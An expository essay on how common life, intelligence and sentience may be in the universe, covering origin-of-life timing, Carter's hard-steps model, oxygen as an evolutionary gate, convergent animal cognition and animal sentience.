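Even if we knew exactly when life began on Earth, we could only infer how readily it begins on planets like the early Earth. Kipping describes his result as a prediction of what would happen if Earth's history ran again, and he warns that Earth's conditions may be incredibly rare. Nobody yet knows which conditions matter for life to begin. *What the earliest evidence for life tells us* (Westall, 2025) states that no record remains of the environment in which life emerged.

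The rate λ probably also varies between planets, which Spiegel and Turner say would bias our estimate upwards. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 habitable planets have a rate of 10 per billion years and the other 9,900 have a rate of 0.0001. After a billion years, all of the first 100 would probably have life, and only about one of the others would. Nearly everyone who evolved on these planets would find that life had started early on their planet, and might conclude that it starts easily on habitable planets in general, which would be false for 99% of them.

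### What a second origin would add

The discovery of life that began independently of ours would be much stronger evidence, because we would exist with or without it. Spiegel and Turner calculated the effect of finding that life had begun separately on Mars, assuming that Mars had the same λ as Earth and half a billion years in which life could begin. The chance of an origin there is

1 − exp(−0.5λ)

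This probability is close to 1 at a very high rate, 1 in 2,000 at a rate of 0.001, and 1 in 200 billion at a rate of 10⁻¹¹. Life's early start on Earth counts equally against all low rates, but a second origin on Mars would count more heavily against lower rates.

The strength of the evidence would also depend on how many planets researchers had searched. Mars is one of the first places anyone has looked. If astronomers had to examine 1,000 exoplanets to find one with life, the natural estimate would be that about one in a thousand such planets has detectable life. That would still rule out the very lowest rates.

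### Separate origins or a shared ancestor

Life on Mars might not have begun separately from life on Earth, because meteorites could have carried microbes between the planets. If life on both planets had the same origin, we would still know of only one case of life beginning. The chance of finding life on Mars would then depend on how easily microbes survive the journey, so the calculation above would no longer apply.

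Biologists could test whether life elsewhere shares an ancestor with ours by comparing features that could have been different. All known cells use the same genetic code, left-handed amino acids, and the molecule ATP to carry energy. Moody and colleagues list these shared features as evidence that all known cells are related. If Martian microbes used our genetic code, they would almost certainly be relatives. If they used right-handed amino acids and a different code, a separate origin would be much more likely. Left-handed amino acids alone would prove little, because an independent origin might have matched ours by chance. Sharing common amino acids would also prove little, because asteroids contain many of them.

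These tests need well-preserved biological molecules, which the ancient spotted rock at Bright Angel may lack. Its minerals and isotopes could therefore prove that Mars had life but leave λ uncertain.

*A New Study Points to Two Origins of Life on Earth* (Callier, 2026) describes a proposal that bacteria and archaea evolved independently from a shared, non-living ancestor. Free-living cells would then have arisen twice, which suggests that this last step was not extremely hard. But the chemistry that led to the shared ancestor, including the genetic code, would still have arisen only once, as far as we know.

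If life began on Mars and then came to Earth, Kipping's argument for fast abiogenesis would change little. Mars is smaller and cooled sooner, so life there could have had up to about 300 million years to begin before LUCA's date. The minimum odds for fast abiogenesis become 9 to 1, or 10.5 to 1 if Earth is assumed to stay habitable longer.

Transfer between stars is much less plausible. Kipping estimates that an interstellar object hits Earth about once every 200 million years. That is roughly the time between the first oceans and LUCA, so nearly every such object would have to carry life for transfer to be a likely source of life on Earth. If life did spread between stars, inhabited planets would tend to cluster, and finding life near Earth would be weaker evidence about the rest of the galaxy. *Quantifying the information impact of future searches for exoplanetary biosignatures* (Balbi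 and Grimaldi, 2020) allows for such clustering.

### What finding nothing would show

Suppose a fraction f of planets have some sign of life, and astronomers examine N of them with observations that would certainly reveal it. The chance that they find nothing is (1 − f)^N. Setting this equal to 5% gives an upper limit on f, at 95% confidence, of about

3 / N

If 100 clean observations find nothing, fewer than 3% of such planets probably have the sign. For small surveys, the exact limit is somewhat lower than 3 / N, where N is the number of clean observations.

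Angerhausen, Balbi and colleagues (2025), in *What if we find nothing?*, used a stricter standard of 99.9% and found that astronomers would need about 40 clean observations to lower the limit to 20%, and about 80 to lower it to 10%. They applied their method to two proposed space missions, the Large Interferometer for Exoplanets (LIFE) and NASA's Habitable Worlds Observatory (HWO). The table also gives the exact 95% limits for comparison.

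| Survey that finds nothing | Planets | 95% limit | 99.9% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIFE, 2-metre mirrors | 6 | 39% | 57% |
| LIFE, 3.5-metre mirrors | 16 | 17% | 28% |
| HWO, looking for oxygen | 17 | 16% | 26% |
| HWO, looking for water | 20 | 14% | 23% |
| LIFE, 3.5-metre mirrors, wider habitable zone | 38 | 8% | 13% |

Real observations are less certain. If half the planets turn out to be the wrong type, such as small relatives of Neptune in a survey of rocky planets, astronomers can make up for it by observing twice as many. But a larger survey can't fully make up for misread planets. If astronomers are only 80% sure of each non-detection, then in the worst case they missed the sign on 20% of the planets. Angerhausen and colleagues show that the best estimate of f then cannot fall below 20%, however large the survey. In their calculations, a 5% chance of misreading each planet does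 more harm than a 50% chance that it is the wrong type.

That floor exists because nobody knows how many planets astronomers misread. If tests showed that a telescope reliably detects the sign on half of the planets that have it, the 95% limit would double to about 6 / N, and a larger survey could still lower it.

The limit also applies only to the sign being searched for, so a search for oxygen could miss many planets like the early Earth. Angerhausen and colleagues therefore recommend asking about something observable, such as how many planets of a given size and temperature have both oxygen and methane.

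Even a small survey could test the claim that life starts quickly. If abiogenesis is fast on Earth-like planets, almost all such planets that stay habitable should have life. If half of these show a detectable sign at any given time, the chance that 17 clean observations would all find nothing is about 1 in 130,000. Finding nothing would therefore be strong evidence that life rarely starts on planets like those surveyed, or that its signs are much harder to see than expected. It would not show how rare life is, because a survey of 17 planets would almost certainly find nothing whether life begins on one planet in a million or one in a trillion.

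## Whether the steps from microbes to intelligence are improbable

Even if life begins easily, technological life could be very rare, because evolution may seldom get from microbes to anything like a human. On Earth that took about 4 billion years. Some researchers attribute the delay to a series of unlikely accidents. Others think Earth took billions of years to become suitable for large animals.

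### Carter's coincidence

The argument that these steps are improbable goes back to the physicist Brandon Carter's *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution* (1983). Carter noticed that humans evolved roughly halfway through the Sun's expected life of 10 billion years. Evolution and the burning of a star are almost unrelated, so there is no obvious reason for them to take similar amounts of time.

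Carter considered how long intelligence would typically take to evolve on a planet like Earth if the planet stayed habitable forever:

- **Much less time than the Sun lasts.** In that case we should have evolved when Earth was young. Carter found it "hard to think of any particular reason" for such a long delay.
- **About as long as the Sun lasts.** This would be a coincidence between unrelated processes.
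- **Much more time than the Sun lasts.** Most planets would then become uninhabitable before intelligence evolved. On the few lucky ones it would usually evolve late, since a slow process is more likely to finish in a long time than in a short one.

Carter concluded that intelligence usually takes much longer to evolve than the Sun lasts, and that civilisations like ours are therefore extremely rare. His argument relies on an observation selection effect, because observers can exist only on planets where intelligence evolved in time.

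He attributed the slowness to a few "hard steps", evolutionary transitions expected to take much longer than a planet stays habitable. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter, 2007) compares a hard step to throwing two sixes in a row, which is likely in hundreds of throws but unlikely in a dozen.

### How hard steps are spaced

Suppose that intelligence requires n hard steps in a fixed order, and that each happens at random at its own steady rate λ. In a time t that is short compared with the expected wait, the chance of a particular step is about λt. Multiplying the chances for all n steps gives λ₁λ₂…λₙtⁿ. Only one of the n! possible orders is the right one, so the chance of finishing by time t is about

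P(t) = λ₁λ₂…λₙ tⁿ / n!

With five steps, doubling the time makes success 32 times more likely.

Among planets that finish within their habitable window, T, the share that had finished by time t is P(t) / P(T). The rates cancel, leaving (t/T)ⁿ. With five steps, only one successful planet in 32 finishes in the first half of its window.

The rates also cancel for the earlier steps. On successful planets, the n dates are spread like n darts thrown at random at a line of length T. The darts cut the line into n + 1 pieces, and no piece tends to be longer than any other, so the average length is

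T / (n + 1)

The last piece is the habitable time left after intelligence evolves. If Earth's window opened 4.5 billion years ago and closes 1 billion years from now, T is 5.5 billion years. Five steps would then be about 0.9 billion years (5.5 / 6) apart on average.

*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) surveys the steps that researchers have proposed. The table compares the model with the five most popular steps. Complex cells have a nucleus, like the cells of animals, plants and fungi.

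| Candidate step | Average date in the model (billion years ago) | Earth's record (billion years ago) |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 3.6 | At least 3.7 |
| Photosynthesis that makes oxygen | 2.7 | By 2.4 |
| Complex cells | 1.8 | By about 1.8 |
| Animals | 0.8 | About 0.6 |
| Humans | 0.1 in the future | Now |

The match is weak evidence because each date in the model has a standard deviation of 0.8 to 1 billion years, so very different histories would also have fitted. Earth's steps are, if anything, a little too regular. Mills and colleagues calculate that the gaps between them vary by 0.2 to 0.4 billion years, while gaps between random dates would usually vary by about 0.8 billion. People chose these candidate steps after seeing the record, and some were looking for evenly spaced ones.

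Because the rates cancel, the dates also can't show how improbable intelligence is. If each of the five steps has an expected wait of 50 billion years, about one planet in 8 million completes all five in time. If each has an expected wait of 500 billion years, about one in 750 billion does. Observers on those planets would find almost the same average spacing between steps in both cases.

### How many steps

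If the time left is about T / (n + 1), the number of steps is roughly

n = T / (time left) − 1

In 1983 Carter assumed that Earth would stay habitable for about as long as the Sun burns hydrogen. That leaves 5 billion years out of 10 billion, for which the formula gives one step. Carter concluded that there were one or two steps, and his candidates were the genetic code and the final development of the human brain.

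Climate models later predicted that Earth would remain habitable for complex life for only about 1 billion more years, which raises the estimated number of improbable steps to four or five. *Implications of an anthropic model of evolution for emergence of complex life* (Watson, 2008) gave a best guess of four and an upper limit of just under ten. Carter's 2007 paper favoured five, or six if life began on Mars and then travelled to Earth.

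These numbers depend heavily on the forecast of how long the biosphere will last. *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan* (2025) discusses a newer estimate that it has 1.86 billion years left. With that estimate, the formula gives only two or three steps.

*Is there anybody out there?* (2008), a press release about Andrew Watson's model, lists his four steps as bacteria, complex cells, specialised cells and intelligence with language. It gives each a probability of at most 10%, which makes the chance of all four less than 0.01%. But that figure holds only if evolution had four hard steps, which is disputed.

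### Estimating the waiting times

In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (2021), Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues chose four transitions (the emergence of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and intelligence) and estimated how long each would typically take, without assuming that any of them was hard.

Their prior gave equal weight to each power of ten for the average wait, from 10⁻¹⁴ billion years (about as long as a fast bacterium takes to divide) to 10¹⁰ billion years. They then updated on the dates in Earth's record, correcting for the selection effect.

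| Chance that intelligence evolves in time on a planet like Earth | Probability before using the dates | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1% | 18% | 0.03% |
| Above 1 in 10¹² | 39% | 1.4% |
| Above 1 in 10²⁴ | 71% | 11% |

They therefore gave an 89% probability that the odds are 1 in 10²⁴ or lower. The observable universe has very roughly 10²⁴ stars, so we could easily be alone in it.

The dates are strong evidence against short waits, since a step that typically takes 0.1 billion years would almost never take 1 billion, but because of the selection effect they are almost no evidence against long waits. They therefore shift probability from short waits to long ones, and how far it can shift depends on the longest wait the prior allows.

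Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge that any upper limit on the average wait for a transition is controversial, but they defend a high one by arguing that some transitions may have needed a precise combination of many rare events. With four steps, their model gives even odds that intelligence has more than a 10% chance of evolving only if the average wait is capped at about 4 billion years. They consider caps like that unrealistically low. The extremely small probabilities come mostly from the prior, while the fossil record provides the evidence that the steps were not fast.

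Even that evidence depends on the assumption that each step could have happened at any time after the one before it. If complex cells could not have evolved until the air contained oxygen, a wait of 2 billion years does not show that they evolve slowly.

The team tested a version of this objection in one variant of the model, where land vertebrates could not evolve until oxygen rose about 0.8 billion years ago, and intelligence could not evolve until there were land vertebrates. This made fast steps much more plausible, but the model still gave a probability of over 60% to odds worse than 1 in 10¹². However, the original prior for two steps already gave such odds a probability of about 34% before any dates were used.

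The conclusion also assumes that our existence is no evidence about how common observers are. A rule called the self-indication assumption gives more weight to hypotheses that imply more observers, which makes it very improbable that the steps are extremely slow. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues object that the rule would also favour almost any bizarre theory that implies enough observers.

### Why a step might seem to have happened only once

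Another argument for hard steps is that each seems to have happened only once. Eyes evolved perhaps 40 times, so they are not very improbable. All organisms with complex cells, by contrast, descend from a single ancestor. Mills and colleagues describe several ways in which an easy step could also appear to have happened only once.

Some lineages may have died out without leaving a trace. The ancestors of algae and plants gained the ability to photosynthesise by taking in a bacterium more than a billion years ago. Biologists long thought this had happened only once, until they realised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done it separately 90 to 140 million years ago. They know of three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella*, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If those three had lived and died out a billion years ago, palaeontologists would almost certainly not have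 recognised a separate origin.

A successful lineage may also prevent others from evolving the same ability. Bacteria evolved two main ways to get energy from light, one using chlorophyll and the other using a pigment called retinal. One proposal is that they complement each other so well that they leave no room for a third. The first bacteria to make oxygen may also have outcompeted any others that were starting to evolve that ability.

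Finally, a lineage may destroy the conditions that allowed it to evolve. The chemistry that produced life probably needed air without oxygen. Once photosynthesis had added oxygen to the air, life could not easily have begun again.

These examples weaken the argument that a step is improbable if it happened only once. They do not show that complex cells or oxygen-making photosynthesis evolved more than once, and Mills and colleagues do not claim to have disproved the hard-steps model. It is already doubtful that animals are unique, since at least four other groups, including land plants and kelp, have evolved complex bodies made of many cells. Animals differ from these groups in that their cells can swallow other cells.

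### Oxygen as a gate

Mills and colleagues also propose a reason for the delay, which Carter could not explain. They argue that each evolutionary step depended on environmental conditions and followed once those conditions were in place. The clearest example of such a condition is oxygen.

Earth's air had almost no oxygen until 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago. The level then stayed far below today's for more than a billion years. Common estimates are 1% to 10% of the present level, though some are lower. Oxygen settled near its present level only about 400 million years ago.

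| Step | Oxygen needed (share of today's level) | When the air had enough |
|---|---|---|
| Complex cells | 0.001% to 0.4% | By about 2.2 billion years ago |
| Animals | About 0.1% to 1% | Disputed |
| Humans | 53% to 59% | Reliably from about 0.4 billion years ago |
| Fire in the open air | 88% | From about 0.4 billion years ago |

The figure for humans comes from the highest permanent settlements. If it is right, people could not have lived on Earth during the first 91% of its history. Measured from when the air became breathable, humans took about 0.4 billion years to evolve, instead of more than 4 billion.

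The case is weaker for animals. By some estimates, there was enough oxygen for them hundreds of millions of years before they appeared, in which case something else delayed them. One experiment does suggest that low oxygen could have kept early animals small. Yeast that grows in clusters evolved larger clusters with no oxygen or with 72% of today's level, but cluster size changed much less at 27%. However, the ancestors of animals probably had whip-like flagella that could stir the water and bring in more oxygen, which yeast cannot do.

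Photosynthesis came before oxygen, so oxygen cannot explain when photosynthesis arose. Some researchers think the early oceans were above 70 °C, too hot for the bacteria that make oxygen, but many climate models give ocean temperatures between 0 and 40 °C.

Carter had already answered an earlier version of the oxygen argument in 2007. He pointed out that bacteria had produced the oxygen, and suggested that sexual reproduction later sped up evolution and led to more varied organisms. When these organisms died, carbon in their remains was buried instead of using up oxygen. If the rise of oxygen depended on hard steps, it can't replace them as an explanation for the delay.

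Mills and colleagues reply that the rise in oxygen may have been inevitable once photosynthesis evolved. In some models oxygen overwhelms the gases that consume it within about 100,000 years, while in others this takes hundreds of millions of years and depends on slow changes in volcanoes and continents. They accept that if the rise depended on luck, Earth's history had "geologic" hard steps. These would matter as much as biological ones to estimates of how common intelligence is.

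If Earth needed about 4 billion years to make its air breathable and stays habitable for only about 5.5 billion, two largely unrelated processes took similar amounts of time. This coincidence isn't very surprising. Suppose, for illustration, that successful planets without hard steps could take anywhere from 0.5 to 5.5 billion years to produce observers, with equal weight for every doubling of the time. About a third would take more than 2.5 billion years, compared with about 98% of successful planets with five hard steps. Our late arrival then favours hard steps by a Bayes factor of about 3, or about 8 if the range starts at 10 million years. Brewer and colleagues also describe our position near the end of Earth's habitable window as only weak evidence that intelligence evolves slowly.

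Oxygen may also have built up more slowly in Earth's air than it does on most planets. Mills and colleagues suggest that it could build up much sooner elsewhere, or never, but nobody knows which is typical.

### The origin of complex cells

Complex cells are a good test case because both accounts can plausibly explain why they took so long to appear. They most likely arose when a simple cell called an archaeon took in a bacterium. The bacterium's descendants became mitochondria, the parts of the cell that use oxygen to release energy from food.

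Snyder-Beattie and colleagues describe two reasons why the merger of an archaeon and a bacterium that led to complex cells could have been extraordinarily unlikely. Cells need elaborate machinery to swallow other cells, and only complex cells have it, so it is unclear how the archaeon took in the bacterium. The bacteria also endangered their host. When some of them burst, pieces of their DNA would have inserted themselves into the host's genes and disrupted its proteins. Modern complex cells have a nucleus and editing machinery that protect them from this. The first ones would have had to evolve such defences before the damage wiped out their tiny population.

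The amoeba *Paulinella* took in a bacterium and kept it, more than a billion years after a cell first did so. This shows that such a merger can happen again, but it does not answer this argument, because the amoeba already had a nucleus and all the other machinery of a complex cell.

The timing is better evidence for the oxygen account. Most estimates for the first complex cells fall between 1.6 and 1.9 billion years ago. If these cells needed oxygen, the delay to explain is the roughly 0.5 billion years after oxygen became available, rather than the roughly 2 billion years after life began.

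A rough calculation shows how strongly the timing of complex cells favours an easy step. If complex cells evolve readily once there is oxygen, we would expect them to appear soon after it rises. If they are a hard step and the last one needed, they could have appeared at any time in the 3.3 billion years between the rise of oxygen and the end of Earth's habitable window, with a 15% chance of appearing in the first 0.5 billion. If two more hard steps had to follow, that chance rises to 39%, because planets where complex cells appear early are more likely to complete the later steps. The Bayes factor in favour of an easy step is therefore between 2.6 and 6.6.

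This is modest evidence, and the dates are uncertain. Some fossils from the period look like complex cells but do not clearly belong to any known group. Mills and colleagues suggest that they could be the remains of lineages that arose from separate mergers and later died out. Proof of even one such merger would show that the step had happened twice, which would be far stronger evidence than the timing.

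Laboratory work could also help show whether these steps are improbable. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues predict that biologists will need to invoke exceptionally rare events to explain the origin of complex cells. That prediction would be wrong if someone found an easy route from simple cells to complex ones.

### Replies to the oxygen account

In the Nautilus article *We Might Not Be So Strange* (2025), Watson accepts that the basic hard-steps model leaves out delays in Earth's development. He had noted earlier that complex cells seem to have appeared soon after oxygen did, but he still thinks some steps were hard.

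*The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* (Watson, 2025) combines the two accounts. Each hard step sets off changes in the whole planet that take hundreds of millions of years to finish, and the next step cannot happen until they do. With these delays, the model needs only two or three hard steps, because less time is left for random waiting. If delays took up 2 billion of the 5.5 billion years, for example, 3.5 billion would remain, and the formula would give 3.5 / 1 − 1, or 2.5 steps.

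The astrobiologist Michael Wong told Nautilus that he was sympathetic to the oxygen account but did not think Mills's team had made a "slam-dunk case". The physicist Paul Davies told the magazine that the matter was "far from proven either way". He added that the origin of life is the hardest step to assess because every later step happened through Darwinian evolution, a known process.

### What planets with microbes should look like

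The accounts make different predictions about planets where life has begun. Watson expects telescopes to find only the kinds of signs that life produced in Earth's Archean eon, before oxygen built up. Mills and colleagues expect many older planets to have oxygen too.

| What is hard after life begins | Atmospheres of inhabited, Earth-like planets | Technology |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen-making photosynthesis, or the build-up of oxygen | Almost all Archean-like, even on old planets | Very rare |
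| Only a later step, such as complex cells | Oxygen common on older planets | Very rare |
| Nothing | Oxygen common on older planets | Common on planets that are old enough |

A fairly small sample could distinguish the first row from the other two. If half of all inhabited planets of Earth's age would have detectable oxygen without a hard step, the chance of finding oxygen on none of ten such planets would be about 1 in 1,000. A single planet whose oxygen clearly came from photosynthesis would be strong evidence against the claim that photosynthesis almost never evolves.

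The main difficulty is that a planet can have oxygen but too little to detect, as may have been true of Earth for much of its history. Ozone, which forms from oxygen, is another possible sign. *A Statistical Method for Constraining the Capability of the Habitable Worlds Observatory* (2025) addresses how well that proposed telescope could determine when ozone appears on planets like Earth. Astronomers would also need to know the planets' ages, because a young planet without oxygen would fit either account.

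Since bacteria can make oxygen by themselves, atmospheres could refute Watson's prediction and still leave a hard step between bacteria and engineers.

Red dwarfs can last about a trillion years. Under the hard-steps model, the chance of completing n hard steps in time t grows as tⁿ, so a planet that stays habitable 200 times as long as Earth has 40,000 times the chance of completing two. Most observers should then live around red dwarfs, unless something makes the planets there unsuitable. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore predict that red dwarf planets are at least 10,000 times less hospitable to complex life than Earth. If intelligence usually evolves within 5 billion years, the extra time makes little difference, and red dwarf planets need not be so inhospitable to explain why we orbit a different kind of star.

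But this prediction includes observers who will live hundreds of billions of years from now. The universe is only 13.8 billion years old, so red dwarf planets have had less than three times as long as Earth's habitable window. For two hard steps, that extra time makes success less than eight times as likely. Evidence that red dwarf planets are habitable would therefore be a serious problem for the model only if we should expect to be typical of all observers who will ever live.

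## What evolution on Earth shows about intelligence and sentience

Several animals besides humans solve problems flexibly, including some very distant relatives of ours, although the debate about hard steps usually treats intelligence as a single step that only humans completed. The ancestors of birds and mammals separated about 320 million years ago. The ancestors of vertebrates and cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses and cuttlefish, separated more than 550 million years ago, according to *Time in mind*, a review of research on how animals perceive and remember time.

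### Crows that plan and cuttlefish that wait

New Caledonian crows use sticks as tools in the wild. *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems* (Gruber, Schiestl and colleagues, 2019) tested whether the birds can plan several steps ahead. The researchers put the parts of a puzzle in separate compartments around a wooden screen, so that a crow could see only one at a time. In one version, the crow started with a short stick, which it had to use to pull a stone out of a tube. It then had to drop the stone onto a platform in another compartment, making the platform collapse and release some meat. A third compartment held another stick, which was no use for getting the meat.

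Of 14 crows, 11 eventually reached the target of 16 correct choices in 20 trials. A crow choosing at random would reach it in only about one of every 170 sets of 20 trials. In the second year, the team also counted a trial as wrong if a crow inspected one of the options while holding the tool, so the birds had to decide before they set off. They did worse when the puzzle began with a stone, and only four reached the target. Four of eight crows passed a harder test, which mixed these puzzles with trials in which the crow had to ignore both hidden tools and take its stone straight to the food. All the birds had needed a lot of training first.

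The University of Cambridge's *Cuttlefish show their intelligence by snubbing sub standard snacks* describes a 2021 test of self-control in which six cuttlefish could eat a piece of prawn immediately or wait for a live shrimp, which they prefer. All six waited, some for as long as 130 seconds, and those that waited longest also learned fastest in a separate test.

Waiting for better food may not take much intelligence, though. *Accept–reject decision-making revealed via a quantitative and ethological study* reports that *C. elegans*, a worm with about 300 nerve cells, also passes up food when it might find something better later. Alternatively, the worm may be more intelligent than psychologists thought.

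Cuttlefish's performance on a memory test is harder to explain so simply. In *Episodic-like memory is preserved with age in cuttlefish*, researchers offered cuttlefish two foods in different places. After the animal's first meal, its less preferred food became available again in one hour and its preferred food in three. To choose well, it had to keep track of what it had eaten, where, and how long ago. Cuttlefish can do this even in old age.

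Similar mental abilities have evolved in animals with very different brains. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* reports that crows and parrots perform about as well as chimpanzees, although their brains weigh at most 25 grams and a chimpanzee's weighs about 400 grams. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* reports that elephants and whales also separately evolved abilities like those of apes.

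Psychologists disagree about how to interpret such tests. Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, point out that behaviour consistent with planning or memory may have other explanations. They also object that researchers start from human abilities and look for the same ones in other species. A crow and an ape may get similar results in different ways because they have different bodies and senses. This objection matters less for the Drake equation than for psychology, because a species that solves problems flexibly counts towards f_i, the fraction of living planets where intelligence evolves, however it does so.

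### What they all inherited

Cephalopods, birds and mammals did inherit some important features from common ancestors. *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* suggests that true neurons may have first evolved in an ancestor we share with sea anemones. A centralised nervous system probably came later, in an ancestor we share with worms and cephalopods. Birds and mammals also inherited a brain from their common ancestor.

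The repeated evolution of complex cognition is evidence about what happens once a planet has animals with nervous systems, but it does not show how often life produces such animals. Plants and fungi have been evolving for as long as animals have, and neither group has neurons.

Comb jellies might be a second case. These transparent sea animals branched off very early, and part of their nervous system is a continuous net instead of separate cells. *Syncytial nerve net in a ctenophore* describes the possibility that nervous systems evolved at least twice, once in comb jellies and once in other animals. Alternatively, all animals may once have had neurons, which sponges and another simple group later lost. *Molecular and electrophysiological properties underlying calcium signaling in muscle cells of ctenophores*, published in August 2026, treats the question as open. Even if nervous systems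 did evolve twice, both origins were within the animal kingdom, so they would not show how often animals evolve.

### Whether evolution tends towards intelligence

Similar traits often evolve independently in different lineages, which biologists call convergence. The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris has documented many examples. Insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats all evolved flight separately, and sabre-toothed predators evolved among both marsupials and placental mammals. If natural selection repeatedly produces the same traits on Earth, it may produce them on other planets too, and intelligence could be one of them. Frank Drake and Carl Sagan thought the fossil record showed a trend towards larger brains. Sagan argued that there might be many routes to intelligence, each unlikely but together having a substantial probability.

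In *Paleontological Tests*, Lineweaver (2007) argues that evolution shows no general trend toward larger brains relative to body size. Humans have exceptionally large brains for their size, so the brains of our ancestors were bound to have grown. Measuring noses along the line leading to elephants would show an equally impressive trend. In most of the groups that branched off from our line, relative brain size stayed about the same.

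Brains did grow in some other groups, such as dolphins and birds, but Lineweaver doubts that these cases are independent. The common ancestor of dolphins and humans, which lived about 85 million years ago, already had a small brain and genes that had been shaping brains for some 500 million years. He makes a similar point about eyes. The animals that evolved eyes separately had been apart for only about 500 million of life's 4 billion years, or 12% of their history, whereas life on another planet would share none of that history with us.

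Lineweaver adds that large brains do not reliably lead to technology. Dolphins have had large brains for about 20 million years, and octopuses have evolved separately from us for some 600 million years, but neither has built radio telescopes.

Shared history is a good reason not to count dolphins as a fully separate trial, but it is a weaker reason for octopuses. Their ancestors split from ours before either line had much of a brain, so nearly all the brain growth happened afterwards. The 12% figure is misleading here because most of the shared history predates animals.

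Intelligence could also be common on other planets without being a general trend in evolution. If only one animal species in a million evolved it, almost every lineage would show no trend toward it, but a planet with millions of animal species would still have a good chance of producing it.

People disagree partly because they define intelligence differently. Lineweaver defines it as the ability to build radio telescopes, which combines f_i with f_c, the fraction of intelligent species that become detectable. On the broader definition, crows and cuttlefish also count. Their abilities suggest that intelligence evolves fairly readily in animals with nervous systems, while the lack of other telescope builders suggests that technology does not. Even if intelligence evolves readily in such animals, f_i could be tiny, because it also includes every step from the first microbes to animals.

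### One species with technology

Only one species on Earth has built a technological civilisation. Mussini notes in *Children of time* that estimates of how many civilisations exist elsewhere often treat this as a one-off, unlikely to happen again even on planets where complex brains have evolved. Each human generation improves on the tools it inherits, and no other living species has taken this cumulative process nearly as far.

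If human intelligence was improbable, it is unclear which part of it was. Mills and colleagues point out that crows and other animals also use tools, so humans may differ from them mainly in degree. They also suggest that the first species with human-like intelligence could prevent a second from living alongside it, which would help explain why only one exists now.

The air has had enough oxygen for fire for about 400 million years, and animals have lived on land for most of that time, but no technological species appeared before humans. If technology arose at random under these conditions, with an average wait of 50 million years, the chance of waiting at least 400 million years would be about 1 in 3,000. Technology therefore probably does not follow quickly once there are animals on land.

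The relevant wait may have been much shorter than this calculation assumes, because large brains appeared only late in the period. As with the hard steps, the selection effect also means that the date barely helps distinguish a long average wait from a far longer one.

### Which animals can feel

Sentience, the capacity to feel things such as pain or pleasure, is separate from intelligence. An animal could feel pain without being good at solving problems. It could also react to injury without feeling anything. Most animals have nociceptors, nerve cells that respond to damage and can trigger a reflex by themselves. *Changing priorities about protective shelters* explains that in humans, additional connections to the brain produce the unpleasant feeling.

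Nobody can observe another animal's feelings directly, so researchers look for markers, which are features of the body or behaviour that are evidence of sentience. *Evaluating animal consciousness* (Andrews, Birch and Sebo, 2025), as quoted by York University, argues that if an animal behaves as humans do, and conscious experience best explains that behaviour in humans, this is some evidence that the animal has conscious experience too.

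The philosopher Jonathan Birch and colleagues used this approach to review more than 300 studies of cephalopods and of crabs, lobsters and their relatives. The United Kingdom then recognised these animals as sentient in a 2022 law. *Animal welfare risks from commercial practices involving cephalopod molluscs and decapod crustaceans* describes the evidence as incomplete and notes that scientists still disagree about it.

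One version of the method uses eight markers of pain. *Noxious stimulation induces self-protective behavior in bumblebees* reports that five of them have now been found in bees and their relatives, which might count as "strong evidence for pain" under that version.

| Marker found in bees or their relatives | What researchers have to study |
|---|---|
| Nociceptors | Nerve cells |
| Brain regions that combine information from different senses | The brain |
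| Weighing harm against other needs | An animal's choices when the costs and rewards change |
| Learning from unpleasant experiences | An animal's behaviour over repeated trials |
| Protecting itself after a harmful stimulus | An animal's behaviour after the stimulus |

Telescopes can't observe any of these markers on a planet around another star. The atmosphere of a planet such as K2-18 b could look the same whether or not animals lived there. A radio signal would be evidence of engineering, but it wouldn't reveal anything about the engineers' nerves or responses to injury. Even if we could examine life on another planet directly, markers that rely on neurons might not apply if it evolved separately from ours.

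### Why sentience may be commoner than technology

According to *Effects of analgesia on the response to a noxious stimulus*, most scientists accept that all vertebrates can feel pain. If so, Earth may have had sentient animals for about 500 million years, 5 million times as long as it has had radio. The ratio would be smaller if technology lasted a long time. But technology on Earth also required many things that sentience did not, including fire, dry land and a way to pass on skills, so many planets could have animals that feel pain but no species that builds a transmitter.

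Human sentience is weak evidence that sentience is likely to evolve, because we had to be sentient to ask the question. The same selection effect applies to the existence of life on Earth. Octopuses and bees could be better evidence, because we could exist without them, but only if they evolved sentience separately rather than inheriting it from an ancestor they share with us. Nobody knows whether they did.

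One argument against animal consciousness uses the self-sampling assumption, the rule that you should reason as if you were a random member of all observers. You were certain to be human if only people are conscious, but had less than a 1% chance if the world has a trillion conscious animals as well as 8 billion people. Your being human would then be strong evidence that animals are not conscious. Brian Lacki's *The Noonday Argument* (2021) points out that the same rule would also favour solipsism, the idea that you are the only conscious being. This seems a better reason to distrust the rule than to doubt that dogs can feel pain.

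### From technology to experience

*The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness* (Schwitzgebel and Pober, 2026) argues that if astronomers found alien technology, we should assume its makers were conscious unless we had a specific reason for doubt. The paper uses "conscious" to mean having experiences, which is close to what sentience means here.

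Their argument concerns "behaviourally sophisticated" species, which pursue complex goals and communicate and cooperate in complex ways. A species that built radio telescopes would almost certainly qualify. The philosophers assume that at least a thousand such species evolve in the observable universe, or about one per billion galaxies. If humans were the only conscious species among them, we would be in an extraordinarily special position, as if Earth were at the exact centre of the universe. We should assume that we are not in such a position unless we have evidence that we are.

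So far, this suggests only that conscious species are not extremely rare. Even if only one in ten were conscious, we would not need much luck to be one of them. Schwitzgebel and Pober therefore add that if only some of these species are conscious, they should differ from the rest in some other important way. Unless we know of such a difference, such as a species being unable to learn flexibly, we should assume the species is conscious.

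Some researchers dispute the assumption of a thousand species. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, for example, think we could easily be alone in the observable universe. But the question would become urgent only after a detection, and finding technology near a neighbouring star would make the existence of many such species much more likely.

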